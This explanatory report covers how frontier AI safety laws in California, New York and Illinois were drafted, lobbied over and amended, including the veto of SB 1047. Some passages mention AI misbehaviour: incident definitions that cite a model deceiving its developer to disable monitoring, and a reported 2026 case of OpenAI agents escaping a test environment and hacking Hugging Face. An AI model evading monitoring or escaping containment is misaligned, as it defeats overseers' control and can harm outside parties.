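# Insider accounts of how AI safety policy is made in Silicon Valley and Washington

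## Who shapes AI safety bills, and who has described it from the inside?

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that puts duties on the developers of the most capable AI models to prevent large-scale harm. American legislators have been writing such bills since 2023. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted one, but Congress had not. All three state laws cover "frontier models", which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The heaviest duties fall on the few developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts only a handful of models above the computing threshold and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

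Legislators vote on AI safety bills, but company staff, lobbyists, advocates, aides and governors' lawyers also work on the wording, mostly in meetings that leave no public minutes. Outsiders learn about those meetings largely from people who attended them. An insider account is a description of policymaking by someone who took part in it, on the record or anonymously.

### What a safety bill requires

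The central duty is to publish a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework" in California's SB 53. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators shortly before the final votes, a large developer must explain in this plan how it decides that a model may have become dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft. The developer, not the state, sets the standard and must then keep to it. For example, a company that has promised in its plan to let an outside group test each new model breaks the law if it skips that test. It may rewrite the plan but must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

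Testing duties work in the same indirect way. The three laws require that, by the time a large developer releases a new model, it publish a summary of how it assessed "catastrophic risk" and what it found, but they don't prescribe a particular test. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

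Developers must report safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model that deceived its developer to disable monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The definitions of an incident are narrow. For example, the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

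The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted text of SB 315, adds a requirement that large developers hire an outside auditor every year starting in 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted material, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, but nobody has to certify that a model is safe.

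Penalties are modest. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while the maximum in New York and Illinois is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so publicity and the prospect of a suit by the attorney general probably deter companies more than the fine does.

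### From draft to signature

SB 53 is a convenient example of the route because California publishes so many of the stages. The bill began partly outside the legislature. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by bringing the idea, and often a first draft, to a legislator, who becomes its author. *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis that the California Legislature's staff wrote for the Senate floor, names three such groups as the source of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The bill's author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco.

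A policy committee hears the bill next. According to *Overview of Legislative Process*, from the state's building officials (CALBO), the author presents the bill, witnesses speak for and against it, and members vote on whether to pass it, with or without amendments. At one state Senate hearing, which the news organisation CalMatters transcribed, Senator Thomas Umberg allowed each side two witnesses, who had two minutes each. Everyone else at the microphone could give only their name, affiliation and position. That leaves too little time to rewrite a bill, so lobbyists, the author's office and the committee's staff have to bargain over the text beforehand.

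A bill that costs the state money must also pass an appropriations committee, which can block it without explanation. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Preliminary Results* (2025) gives each bill a line or two. The committee passed one wildfire bill on condition of changes that included removing contractors from the list of eligible bodies. The entry for a bill on beverage containers reads only "Hold in committee."

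Both chambers must then pass the same text in floor votes. The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 to 0. Assembly committee members added yearly outside audits starting in 2030, according to an earlier staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. A later round of amendments removed the audits, and another on September 5, 2025 rewrote much of the remaining text, for instance by sending incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version by 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA SB53* (2025). This last vote came eight days after the rewrite, and the committee's staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

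The governor can sign or veto a bill. Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) announced that he signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. New York's governor can also negotiate changes to a passed bill as a condition of signing it, through what is called a chapter amendment. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that legislators passed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, and she signed the amendment containing the final text on March 27, 2026. People with access to the governor's office could therefore still influence the wording for nine months after the vote.

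The rules can still change after a bill is signed. A new office in New York may add reporting requirements by regulation. In California, the Department of Technology must consult industry, academics and others, then advise the legislature every year on whether to redefine which models and developers the law covers.

Congress follows the same outline, but a bill can fail at more points. Any member may introduce a bill, and the draft may come from a lobbyist, a federal agency or an advocacy group. A committee chair decides whether to take it up, and members amend it in a session called a markup. In the Senate, most bills then need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must agree on one text before the president signs or vetoes it. Few bills get through this process on their own, so members try to attach their proposals to large bills that Congress can hardly avoid passing. *November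 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to add stricter controls on AI chip exports to the year-end defence bill. Lobbyists in this situation shift their work from hearings to the few leaders and aides who decide what the large bill will contain.

### The people around a bill

An AI company's policy team sets its position on a bill and presents it to officials. The team may also hire contract lobbyists, outside professionals who argue a client's case and have often worked for legislators.

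Trade associations lobby on behalf of the companies that fund them, which lets a company oppose a bill without being named as an opponent. TechNet, a network of technology executives, is active in state capitals as well as Washington. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents internet and communications firms. NetChoice is best known for suing states over their internet laws, and Chamber of Progress presents itself as the industry's centre-left voice. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represents large hardware, software and internet companies, chiefly to national governments. In the September 2025 register of positions on SB 53, the only large frontier developer listed under its own name was Anthropic, which supported the bill. The nine opponents, outright or conditional, were all business groups.

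Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own stakes in young AI companies, and commonly argue that rules aimed at giants end up burdening start-ups. Safety groups, on the other side, sponsor bills, supply drafts and find witnesses. Their coalition for SB 53 had 56 entries in the register, three of them for Encode under slightly different names, and included AI research groups, trade unions, parents' organisations and the University of California. But the number of supporters is a poor guide to influence. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill in several significant ways "to address opposition concerns".

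Legislators' aides meet all of these people, draft amendments and advise on votes. Committee staff write the analyses that members read before a hearing. Governors' staff negotiate over what the governor will sign. White House staff send Congress proposals for laws and draft executive orders, which direct federal agencies.

### Positions and terms

An organisation that lobbies on a bill usually declares a formal position. Each organisation defines its own terms, but the definitions vary little. "Support" means working to pass the bill, and "oppose" means working to defeat it. ACSA's *Legislative Policy Committee Positions* (2010), from the state's school administrators, defines "support if amended" as support "only if it is amended" to meet the group's concerns. Groups take the position "oppose unless amended" when they want to negotiate. California State PTA's *Legislative Bill Positions*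 uses it for a bill with some objectionable provisions, which the PTA's lobbyist then works on with the bill's author. A neutral group doesn't lobby for or against the bill. Opponents who have won enough changes often move to neutral, which can help the bill's author nearly as much as support.

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force. A moratorium temporarily bars states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, count two failed attempts in Congress in 2025 to bar state AI regulation. They also doubt that the president can do this by executive order, since the agency he has asked to consider a federal standard probably lacks the authority to override state law.

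Most of the political money goes through super PACs and advocacy nonprofits. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. An advocacy nonprofit is a tax-exempt group that may campaign on issues without naming its donors.

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the industry they govern instead of the public. People accuse companies of it both for weakening bills and for endorsing them. Anthropic's letter on SB 53 shows why the charge is hard to settle. The company wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". A sceptic can read this as an industry writing its own habits into law. Anthropic argued in the same letter that without a law, competition would push developers to cut back their safety programmes. A common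 form of the charge is that large firms want rules in order to burden small rivals. This fits SB 53 badly, because smaller developers are exempt from most of its duties, and the business groups complained about that exemption.

### Where insider accounts come from

The public record shows what changed in a bill. In California, an amendment must go "across the desk", in the words of the California Legislative Counsel's *Glossary*, before legislators can consider it, and anyone can compare the versions. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) prints successive summaries of the bill with deletions and insertions, including the deletion of "in specific detail" from the description of the safety plan. The record doesn't show who asked for that deletion, or what they offered or threatened. Lobbyists often send such requests as a redline, a copy of the bill marked with proposed deletions and insertions, which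 becomes public only if somebody releases it. Hochul also gave no public explanation for moving New York's bill towards California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer could only infer that the California text seemed less exposed to an industry backlash.

Some participants fill this gap by speaking on the record, and others by talking to reporters anonymously. In October 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat who is set to become Speaker of the House in January, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues, citing the news site Semafor, write that a month later some incoming committee leaders, whom they do not name, were lobbying against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. The unattributed account includes a motive, which politicians seldom volunteer about themselves.

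Letters and leaked drafts are more solid evidence because they preserve the exact wording. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for his amendments to SB 53 and asked for more, including at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. Leaked drafts show what somebody considered and dropped. Phillips-Robins and Singer note that SB 53 was an example of a "burdensome" law in a leaked draft of President Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. The published order does not mention SB 53.

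The last kind of source is sworn testimony and documents that the law requires someone to file. Organisations that lobby Congress must report every quarter what they spent and on which issues. From January 2027, large developers must also file a statement in New York, and if they are privately held, the statement must name every owner of 5 percent or more. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day that false information goes uncorrected. Such filings contain little about what anyone argued in a meeting, but filers can be penalised for false entries.

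### The laws in December 2026

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, an update from a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the three state laws' definitions and enforcement as nearly identical and reports that OpenAI has endorsed the laws as the basis of a de facto national standard. Illinois legislators passed theirs 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17 and that registration for developers is open.

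| Law | Status | Incident report due | Yearly outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; safety plan due from 2028 | 72 hours | From 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
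| Federal law | No binding safety law | None | None | None |

A federal executive order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and, according to Crowell & Moring, leaves even the computing threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. The December 2025 order imposes no safety duties on developers. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as an instruction to federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, but as of December 1 their leaders had not settled what an AI bill would contain or which committee would write it.

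## How was California's first major AI safety bill stopped?

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for dangerous abilities and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It would have been the country's first AI safety law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. State Senator Scott Wiener filed a statement of intent in September 2023 and the full bill in February 2024. Both houses passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

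Most of the behind-the-scenes detail about the fight comes from the bill's supporters, who may have been inclined to blame their defeat on money and connections. The opponents set out much of their reasoning in letters, so it is easier to check.

### Origins and sponsors

The blog Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, gives two origins for Wiener's interest. A former girlfriend of the blog's author explained AI risk to Wiener in his office. Wiener also went to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco in 2023, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists argued about the technology's future.

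Three groups sponsored the bill. The first was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that the researcher Dan Hendrycks founded. Nathan Calvin, the lobbying arm's senior policy counsel, became one of the bill's main spokesmen. The second was Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The third was Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the state to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Astral Codex Ten reports a deal to combine this plan with the safety groups' proposals in a single bill.

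### What the bill required and how it changed

The final text covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt with further training). The training also had to use more than a set amount of computing power. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, noted that no known model had yet reached the amount set for newly trained models.

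The bill would have required developers of such models to publish a safety protocol and follow it. They would have had to test whether a model could cause "critical harm", meaning a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million of damage, and be able to shut down any model under their control. An outside auditor would have checked their work every year. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and made cloud computing companies verify the identity of certain customers. SB 53 included neither the audits nor the shutdown requirement.

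Wiener amended the bill repeatedly. The largest set of changes came in mid-August 2024, two weeks after the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent him a 14-page letter of objections.

| Provision | Earlier text | Text sent to Newsom | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Computing threshold only | Cost threshold added | Critics who expected cheaper computing to bring in smaller firms |
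| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" | Andreessen Horowitz, which called the phrase vague |
| Penalties | Available for breaches that had harmed nobody | Only after catastrophic harm or with an imminent risk to public safety | Anthropic |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A Board of Frontier Models | Andreessen Horowitz, which objected to the division's discretion |
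| Sworn statements | Penalty of perjury | No perjury penalty | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Shutdown duty | Unclear for models outside the developer's control | Only models within its control | Open-source developers and investors |

An objection doesn't necessarily cause the amendment that follows it. The evidence of influence is clearest for the rule on penalties, because Anthropic had asked for that change in writing. Under the earlier text, the attorney general could seek penalties from a company that skipped its safety measures even if nothing went wrong. Anthropic wanted developers to write their own plans and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener told Lovely that he was reluctant to go that far, but the amended bill adopted most of Anthropic's proposal.

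Anthropic didn't get every change it asked for. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, from Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, cites the safety researcher Michael Cohen as saying that the company asked unsuccessfully for weaker whistleblower protections, no identity checks by cloud companies, and optional audits. Cohen thought the new rule on penalties would matter less than it seemed, because cautious lawyers would still make most companies comply. The scientist Gary Marcus disagreed, telling KQED that "the bill was watered down" and that its value had become mainly symbolic.

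The amendments changed some minds. Samuel Hammond, a think-tank fellow who had opposed the bill, now called it "a very reasonable bill". But the amendments did not win over the large companies that had publicly opposed it.

### What the companies said

Anthropic came closer to supporting the bill than the other leading developers did. Its first position was "support if amended". After the August changes, it wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Astral Codex Ten counts this as support, although Anthropic's wording is more guarded than an ordinary endorsement.

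OpenAI took no public position until August, when a spokeswoman came out against the bill. The company had told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government to regulate. It later urged Newsom not to sign, arguing that differing state laws would create a confusing patchwork, according to Fortune (2024).

Google and Meta also opposed the bill publicly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that "AI start-ups will just die" without open-source AI. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, endorsed the bill in a post on X that Pluribus News called tepid.

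Trade associations made these positions harder to interpret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill even though Anthropic itself judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Companies also did not speak for all their staff. MPR News (2024) quotes a letter to Newsom from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and dozens of current and former employees of leading AI companies, who called it "feasible and appropriate" to test for severe harms.

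### The case against the bill

Much of the opposition concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and modify them. A developer can't recall downloaded copies or watch what people do with them. Andreessen Horowitz read the shutdown duty as covering such models, which would have made releasing them almost impossible. Wiener said he had never intended this and amended the text to make that clear.

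This amendment did not remove a concern raised by Mark Surman, the president of Firefox maker Mozilla. He said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) that a developer could run every proper test and still be liable after somebody else modified the model and caused harm. The change to "reasonable care" reduced that risk by giving careful developers a defence. But nobody could know in advance what a court would consider careful for a model that strangers can alter, and this uncertainty would probably have made companies such as Meta more hesitant to publish model weights.

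Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill expanded liability well beyond existing law. The firm wrote that contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, whereas the bill would let the attorney general seek penalties of 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, replied that tort law, which governs compensation for harm, already requires developers to take reasonable care. They thought the amended bill mostly spelled out that duty, though they accepted that it gave the state new powers to act against companies that refused to test. The firm's point about contracts is weak for the disasters the bill addressed, because most victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer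 and their losses would not be purely financial.

Investors also said that the bill would burden start-ups. Supporters answered that a company able to spend $100 million training one model could afford to write a safety plan. Andreessen Horowitz responded that young AI companies now routinely raised that much, and that the computing power used to train models was growing about fourfold a year. It also pointed out that the bill as then written covered fine-tuned models no matter how little the fine-tuning cost. This last objection was valid, and the final text addressed it with the $10 million threshold.

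The two sides disagreed more deeply about whether to regulate models or their uses. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that American technology law has usually applied when a product reaches consumers, leaving companies free to research and build. Under that approach, a hospital that uses an AI system for diagnosis would be responsible for its safety in that use. The sponsors worried about deliberate misuse by people who ignore the law. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a terrorist group that adapts a published model. A rule aimed at the group would achieve nothing, so a legislature can usefully regulate only the developer. This argument seems right for weapons and cyberattacks, but it is weaker for harms such as biased lending, where the user is a business that regulators can reach.

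Opponents also said that the science was too young to base legal duties on. Andreessen Horowitz argued that there were no standard measures of AI safety, so neither developers nor auditors could know what would satisfy the law. Supporters noted that the leading companies had already promised to test their models, to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The bill would have made similar promises binding.

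Wiener told Lovely that he would prefer "one strong federal law" but did not expect Congress to pass one. When he wrote California's net neutrality law, telecoms companies had also argued that the issue should be left to Congress, and he believed they were the ones preventing Congress from acting.

Some of the opponents' public claims were stronger than their written legal case. According to Lovely, Andreessen Horowitz's partners told the public that developers would have to certify that their models "cannot be used to cause harm". The bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. In its letter to Wiener, the firm acknowledged that wording and complained instead that the standard was vague. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, warned that developers could be jailed for failing to anticipate misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false". Andreessen Horowitz conceded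 in its letter that perjury requires wilful conduct, but argued that the threat of prosecution would still frighten honest developers.

### How the arguments spread

Supporters of the bill say that Andreessen Horowitz's arguments passed to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then to members of Congress, and finally to Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The texts support some of these steps better than others.

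Andreessen Horowitz began its public campaign against the bill early. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with one of its partners that the firm published on June 19, included the complaint that developers would be liable for what others did with their models. The firm also set up a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

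Li then wrote in Fortune that "this kill switch will devastate the open-source community". Lovely treats the article as repeating the firm's talking points. But a group of University of California academics made the same claim in an open letter, and anyone who read the shutdown clause as broadly as the firm did could have come to the same conclusion independently. So the resemblance alone is weak evidence that Li took the argument from the firm.

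The link from Li to Congress is firmer, because the politicians cited her article. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House referred to it in a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Pelosi also referred to the article in a later statement, describing Li as "one of the top AI thinkers globally".

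Much of the letter's wording came from Lofgren, who had already written that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that the bill was "heavily skewed" towards hypothetical existential risks. The eight members wrote that methods for managing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios". They also complained that it neglected misinformation and deepfakes, a point absent from Andreessen Horowitz's letter to Wiener. The sponsors published summaries of their amendments the same day as the members' letter, so the members' objections could not take account of Wiener's largest concessions.

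These parallels show which texts people had read, but not what changed anyone's mind. A politician who already dislikes a bill will look for an expert to quote, and the citation will be indistinguishable from one by a politician the expert had persuaded. A draft with an investor's edits, or testimony from an aide who was present, would be stronger evidence. *Lies and deception*, an article on Lovely's newsletter, does allege that the firm encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill.

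Wherever the repetition came from, it helped the bill's opponents. By September, Newsom could attribute the case against the bill to senior Democrats and a respected academic, as well as to investors with money at stake.

### Lobbyists, donors and alleged conflicts of interest

Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Kinney is a long-time friend of Newsom's who co-founded the lobbying firm Axiom Advisors shortly after Newsom was elected governor in 2018. Newsom caused controversy during the pandemic by attending Kinney's 50th birthday dinner at an expensive Napa restaurant (CalMatters, 2020). POLITICO's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) reports that the bill's opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some led by people with ties to Newsom.

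The investor Ron Conway also opposed the bill. He had supported both Newsom and Wiener, and in 2021 gave $200,000 to the campaign against removing Newsom from office. Transformer reports that Conway owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. These stakes don't clearly explain his opposition, since OpenAI opposed the bill but Anthropic came to cautiously favour it. Newsom's friendships in the industry extended beyond this dispute. *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) notes that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, is godfather to the governor's oldest child.

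Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, said the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and pointed to the other AI bills Newsom had signed, including a ban on political deepfakes and protections for performers' digital likenesses.

Supporters also accused individual opponents of having conflicts of interest:

- **Fei-Fei Li** had founded an AI company with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, which the Fortune article did not mention. When Newsom named Li to help lead a new group on AI safeguards, Teri Olle of Economic Security California called the choice "ironic". Li replied that if start-up founders and academics had a conflict, so did the leaders of the large technology companies, who had long had "the biggest seat at the table".
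- **Zoe Lofgren** had received hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and venture capital, and her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Lofgren defended her position on its merits, and told Mission Local in 2026 that she did not regret it.
- **Nancy Pelosi** was close to Newsom, and her daughter was a possible rival to Wiener for her House seat. White and Korte report that many people saw Pelosi's intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, but they quote nobody with direct knowledge of her reasons. Pelosi's own explanation was that small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", should dominate AI. By September 2026 Wiener was running for the seat against Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor.

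Each side accused the other of self-interest. Critics of the bill said Hendrycks stood to profit from it through his stake in an AI company, and he gave up shares worth about $20 million. Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who had campaigned hard against the bill, told an audience after the veto, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias." Fortune (2024) reported that Casado wanted investors to stop leading the debate on regulation.

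An interest of this kind is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Li's claim about open-source models has to be judged by the text of the bill, which did not support it after the amendments.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) rejected two of the arguments against the bill. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might need its own rules if Congress did nothing.

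He objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that it covered models according to cost and computing power, while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the public could have "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He added that any regulation should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

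In the press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Astral Codex Ten argued that opponents had feared rules for small models and supporters had promised not to write them, so nobody in the debate had asked for what Newsom seemed to want. One of the blog's sources read Newsom more charitably, as meaning that the state should regulate applications and leave the underlying models alone.

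A year after vetoing the bill, Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on a computing threshold but requires less of developers. This suggests that he objected more to the first bill's audits, shutdown duty and liability than to the thresholds that determined which models it covered, although he may have changed his mind about thresholds by then.

Newsom has since returned to two of the ideas he turned down. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order does not require a shutdown mechanism but asks experts to consider one, along with independent audits (CBS News,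 *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. Calvin made the more modest claim that the state could by then have begun setting up mandatory audits. This is easier to accept, because the bill included audits and outside investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

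### Why the bill passed both houses and then failed

Opponents of SB 1047 outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to a tally that Pluribus News took from a Senate analysis, but the bill still passed the Assembly by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. The industry had more success against other bills in the legislature that year. The Senate Appropriations Committee greatly weakened a bill to fine social media companies for harming children, with amendments close to what Meta had recommended, and the bill's author shelved it. A bill against discrimination by AI systems was also weakened and shelved.

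SB 1047 had some advantages over those bills. It applied directly to only a handful of companies, and Wiener kept removing the provisions that drew the most criticism. Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 percent in a poll whose neutral wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Its famous allies included Hinton and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which made it hard to dismiss as the project of a small movement.

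Opponents may also have saved their effort for the governor. White and Korte write that critics placed more of their hopes in Newsom each time the bill won a vote. Adam Kovacevich, the head of the trade group Chamber of Progress, publicly predicted a veto. If legislators expected one too, they risked little by siding with the public and leaving the unpopular decision to Newsom. This is a guess, since no one has admitted to voting on that basis, but it would explain the wide margins.

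Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that Governor Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry that causes the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, pointed to Newsom's presidential ambitions and the risk of angering technology donors. Both explanations are plausible, but Newsom had also resisted other limits on technology, including restrictions on self-driving trucks, and had said he feared California would lose its lead in AI.

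That record makes it hard to credit the veto to any one lobbyist or donor. Newsom rejected about 18 percent of the bills that reached him that season, according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*, so a veto was not extraordinary in itself. The lobbying probably mattered most by making this veto politically safe, because Pelosi and eight House Democrats had publicly opposed the bill and Newsom could reject it without appearing to side with business against his party.

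The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate vote was large enough, but the Assembly vote was five short of the 54 required, and California legislators had not overridden a governor since 1979. The remaining option was to agree on a text Newsom would sign. Wiener says the governor's office raised none of its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. The sponsors had therefore spent the summer making concessions to Anthropic and other critics without knowing what the governor would accept.

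## How did industry pressure change the laws that passed in California and New York?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Wiener turned their advice into a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after its sponsors agreed to replace most of the text with California's. Companies, investors and trade associations lobbied on both bills, and both lost provisions that industry had attacked.

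### How Wiener built SB 53

The expert group had three leaders. Fei-Fei Li had written the article against SB 1047 that Pelosi and other Democrats cited. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and Jennifer Tour Chayes was a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published its final report in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", meaning that developers could choose their own safety methods but should disclose enough for others to check them. The experts recommended incident reports, independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. The staff of the Assembly privacy committee noted that the experts had compared AI developers' private knowledge of risks with that of tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking causing lung cancer.

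SB 53 followed much of this advice. It left out what developers had disliked most in SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement, and did not ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Soon after the report came out, Wiener wrote to several AI companies asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill", according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, which cites POLITICO.

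The bill was at its strongest in July. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the Assembly privacy committee approved it 9 to 0 after adding outside audits, despite objections from technology companies. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers would define their own safety protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them".

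The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 53 on August 29 with amendments that weakened it, and a larger rewrite followed on September 5.

### What the late amendments removed

Removing the yearly outside audits went against the experts' report, which had stressed independent evaluation. It also weakened the reasoning behind Bauer-Kahan's remark. A company still breaks the law if it ignores its own safety plan, but the state now has to learn of the violation from a whistleblower, an incident report or the company's own publications.

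The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* puts this at $20,000 per life for a disaster that kills 50 people. The comparison is a little unfair, because the fine is a penalty for failing to publish, report or follow a plan and isn't meant to compensate victims.

Early drafts of SB 53 protected whistleblowers who were employees, contractors, board members or corporate officers. The final law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so it doesn't protect outside testers whom developers hire to look for dangerous behaviour. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a company that punishes a protected employee faces a penalty of only $10,000 per violation.

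The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects employees who report a concern only if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Neither condition requires that harm has already happened, so San Francisco Public Press read the law too narrowly when it reported that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, the law protects employees only after a safety problem has hurt someone. But an employee who reports a lawful practice that might kill ten people would meet neither condition, because ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk.

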